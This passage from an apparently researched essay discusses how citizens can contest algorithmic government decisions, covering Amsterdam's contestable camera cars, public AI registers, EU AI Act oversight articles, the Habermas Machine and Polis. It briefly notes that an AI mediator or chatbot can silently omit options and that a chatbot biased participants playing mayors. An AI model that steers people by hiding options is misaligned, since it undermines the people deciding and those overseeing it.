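Claimants also need information that helps them judge whether a decision was correct. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes between *recourse*, in which someone accepts that a decision was correct and tries to get a better one, and contesting a decision that she thinks was wrong. It finds that common methods for explaining AI reveal little about whether a decision was correct. Suppose an agency tells a claimant that she would have received a grant if her income had been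 €200 lower. This doesn't tell her whether the income limit is lawful or whether her neighbour's wages ended up in her file. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) makes the related point that an error may come from outside the model's logic. A copy of the data and the rule would often be more useful for an appeal than this kind of explanation.

AI could make appeals easier for people who cannot afford a lawyer. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that an AI system could explain a decision, list the deadlines and tell claimants what further evidence would help. The agency has an interest in discouraging appeals, so an independent legal aid group would be a safer choice to run the system. Easier appeals would also lead to more appeals, and everyone would wait longer unless there were more staff to decide them.

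### Contestable design in Amsterdam

The design researcher Kars Alfrink and colleagues want developers to plan for disputes from the start. Their framework, "contestable AI by design", has five features: built-in safeguards, controls for correcting the system, explanations, a way to request human intervention, and tools for outside scrutiny. It adds six practices for developing and running a system, such as involving the people affected and checking quality after launch. The framework lets officials override a decision, the people affected contest it, and third parties intervene on behalf of individuals or groups.

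Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Contestable Camera Cars*, showed 17 Amsterdam civil servants a two-minute film about an imaginary system that uses camera cars to find rubbish. In the film, residents complain that the cars make them feel spied on, mistake belongings for rubbish and miss real piles. After the residents discuss this with a city representative, the city changes the system. The film helped the civil servants think through the practical difficulties, but it could not show whether complaints would change a real system. Alfrink and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had validated the framework.

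The civil servants worried that some residents would complain more than others. Residents of affluent areas report rubbish more often and get better service as a result, and the city's real experiments with camera cars were partly meant to correct this. If Amsterdam then adjusted the cars' routes in response to complaints, the same residents could regain their advantage.

They also described problems that no complaints form would solve. After an election, officials update the policy but not necessarily the software that applies it. Staff can misunderstand their own systems too. One team described an image-recognition score of 0.8 as 80 per cent accuracy. The score was

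intersection over union = area that both outlines share / total area that the two outlines cover

where one outline is the system's guess at an object's position and the other is the correct position. It measures how closely the outlines match, not how often the system is right. A resident who was told that the system was 80 per cent accurate would have been arguing about the wrong number.

### Rival models

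Critics with enough data and skill can build their own model and show which assumption the official result depends on, though they cannot force a government to use their model. The Pickering group's program rivalled the consultants' model, and it succeeded partly because the Environment Agency had no affordable plan of its own.

A rival analysis may also have mattered in December 2021, when the Omicron variant of COVID-19 reached Britain. Some official scenarios for England showed thousands of deaths a day without further restrictions. Analysts at the bank JP Morgan pointed out that one of the main models assumed Omicron was as severe as the previous variant, although evidence from South Africa suggested it was milder. The government imposed no further restrictions in England, and deaths stayed far below the worst scenarios. But about 100 Conservative MPs had just voted against the existing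 measures, and their opposition may have influenced ministers more than any model did.

Rival models are expensive, so banks, industries and large charities can produce them more easily than tenants can. If a government publishes its own code and data, a university or a small charity can change one assumption without building a whole model.

### Public registers in Britain and the Netherlands

People can't challenge a system they don't know exists. In 2023 the British government's register of algorithmic tools had fewer than ten entries, while the legal charity Public Law Project had listed more than 40 government tools in its own register. Britain has required central government departments to publish records of certain algorithmic tools since 2024, but a parliamentary committee found only 33 records in January 2025. The number has since grown.

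The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022. In October 2024 the Dutch Court of Audit reported that central government bodies had disclosed 433 AI systems to it, of which only about 5 per cent were in the register. Not every missing entry was a failure, because registration was not yet compulsory and many of the systems were experiments or internal tools that may never affect a citizen. The auditors also found that the bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of their systems.

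Even the 433 systems were only those that officials reported. Researchers could estimate how many tools are missing by comparing two independent lists. Suppose an official register contains 40 tools, reporters find 50, and 10 are on both lists. The register then includes a fifth of the tools that the reporters found. If those tools are typical, it includes a fifth of all tools, and

total tools = 40 / 0.2 = 200

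The true total would probably be higher, because the tools that reporters find most easily are also the most likely to be in the register.

Even a complete register would not give citizens the power to change a decision. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a study that describes Canada's federal AI register as offering "visibility without contestability". Registers would be more useful if each entry listed who can review the tool's decisions and how many of those decisions people have successfully challenged.

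### The EU's rules on oversight and explanation

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that agencies use for benefits, policing and asylum. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. It also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, which it mentions by name.

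Awareness of bias may not help much, since noticing a chatbot's bias did not seem to protect the participants who played mayors from its influence. Green's objection that oversight rules provide little protection also applies to Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

Article 86 lets a person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system ask the agency for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the rule in the SCHUFA case, it applies even if the decision is not fully automated, so an agency could not avoid it by having a clerk sign every file. But it provides only an explanation, and a claimant who wants a different result has to use whatever appeal other laws offer.

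EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 14, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and policing. They did not explicitly postpone Article 86, so its right to an explanation formally began in August 2026, but it may have little force until the definition of a high-risk system takes effect in December 2027. It is therefore too early for evidence on whether either article changes decisions. Neither article would normally apply to a budget forecast or to a chatbot that helps a minister write a policy.

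### AI mediators and Polis

Individual appeals are a poor way to find out what a whole town thinks of a model's assumptions. A council could ask a citizens' panel instead, and two kinds of software might help a large group find where they agree.

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine on more than 5,000 people in Britain and published the results in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members then ranked and criticised the most promising statements and voted on revised versions.

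Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so a trained mediator might have done better. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points, and the revised statements reflected minority criticisms. Results were similar in a sample chosen to resemble the British population.

However, participants did not talk to each other, and the system did not check facts. It searched for statements that people would endorse, and these can be vague or mistaken. The researchers chose the questions, and the AI selected which drafts people saw. An AI mediator can leave out an option without anyone noticing, just as a chatbot can when it gives a minister three options. If a council used an AI mediator to help residents discuss a flood model, the residents would need to be able to change the question and write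 their own statement.

Polis participants submit short statements and vote on other people's, but cannot reply to them. The software sorts voters into groups with similar voting patterns and looks for statements that every group supports. It scores each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement, with a small correction for statements with few votes.

| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone | Polis score |
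|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build it now | 95% | 20% | 76% | 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 |
| Publish the flood data first | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 |

A simple majority count would put "build it now" first, but Polis favours the statement that both groups support.

The best-known use was in Taiwan in 2015, when the government and a group of volunteers asked the public how to regulate Uber. Supporters and opponents of the company agreed on demands such as insurance and fair treatment of taxis, and the government put several into its new rules. By 2018 the process had covered 26 issues, and organisers said that about 80 per cent had led to government action. The results did not bind the government, and the figure does not show how often it would have taken the same action anyway.

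In 2025 nearly 8,000 people around Bowling Green, Kentucky, cast more than a million votes on ideas for the area's future, and Google's AI tools helped to summarise the results. Turnout was high for a local consultation, but the participants were self-selected and local leaders were free to ignore the outcome.

Organisers also frame a Polis discussion, because they write the first statements and decide which submissions to remove. The software groups participants by their votes, so the groups depend on which statements people vote on. If no statement covers the flood model's baseline, the software cannot find agreement on it. Organisers could publish the statements they remove and let people challenge the decisions.

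### Cost, delay and who complains

The work in Pickering suggests that participation can be worth the money. The Ryedale Flood Research Group's *Making Space for People* (2008) puts the cost of its research at less than £110,000, while local newspapers reported that earlier studies of the town's options had cost more than £750,000. Nisbet and colleagues later estimated that the whole scheme's benefits exceeded its costs by £1.9 million over 100 years, within a range of £0.6 million to £3.2 million. The group's work therefore paid for itself if it raised the chance of getting that scheme by

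110,000 / 1,900,000 ≈ 0.06

or about 6 percentage points. At the lowest estimate, it would have needed to raise it by 18 points. The sum leaves out the residents' unpaid time.

The group needed a year. That was reasonable for a town that had been arguing about walls since 2001, but it would have been too slow in March 2020. In an emergency, a government has to rely on quicker checks, such as having a rival team work on the same question overnight. Afterwards, it can let citizens examine the model before the next emergency.

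A right to challenge can also favour those who already have influence. The US Data Quality Act lets people ask federal agencies to correct information the agencies publish. In 2004 *The Washington Post* examined petitions from the law's first 20 months and found 39 that could have had a broad effect on policy. Companies, trade groups or their lobbyists filed 32 of them, and environmental and citizens' groups filed the other seven.

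Appeals against individual decisions can be lopsided too, even when every appeal is justified. Suppose an agency makes 100 mistakes in a rich district and 100 in a poor one. Residents appeal against 60 of the mistakes in the rich district and 15 in the poor one. If every appeal succeeds, the agency corrects 75 mistakes, but 85 remain in the poor district and only 40 in the rich one. To avoid this, the agency could check everyone's files for the same mistake whenever an appeal reveals one. It could also check the files of a random sample of people who never complained.

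For forecasts and simulations, an agency could limit tactical delay by requiring challengers to name the assumption they dispute and what they would replace it with. It would rerun the model only if the change might alter the decision, and would set a deadline for the rerun. Under these rules the agency could dismiss a company's general claim that the science is uncertain, but would still hear the farmers upstream of the river town, because their flood meadow determined whether the barrier covered its cost.
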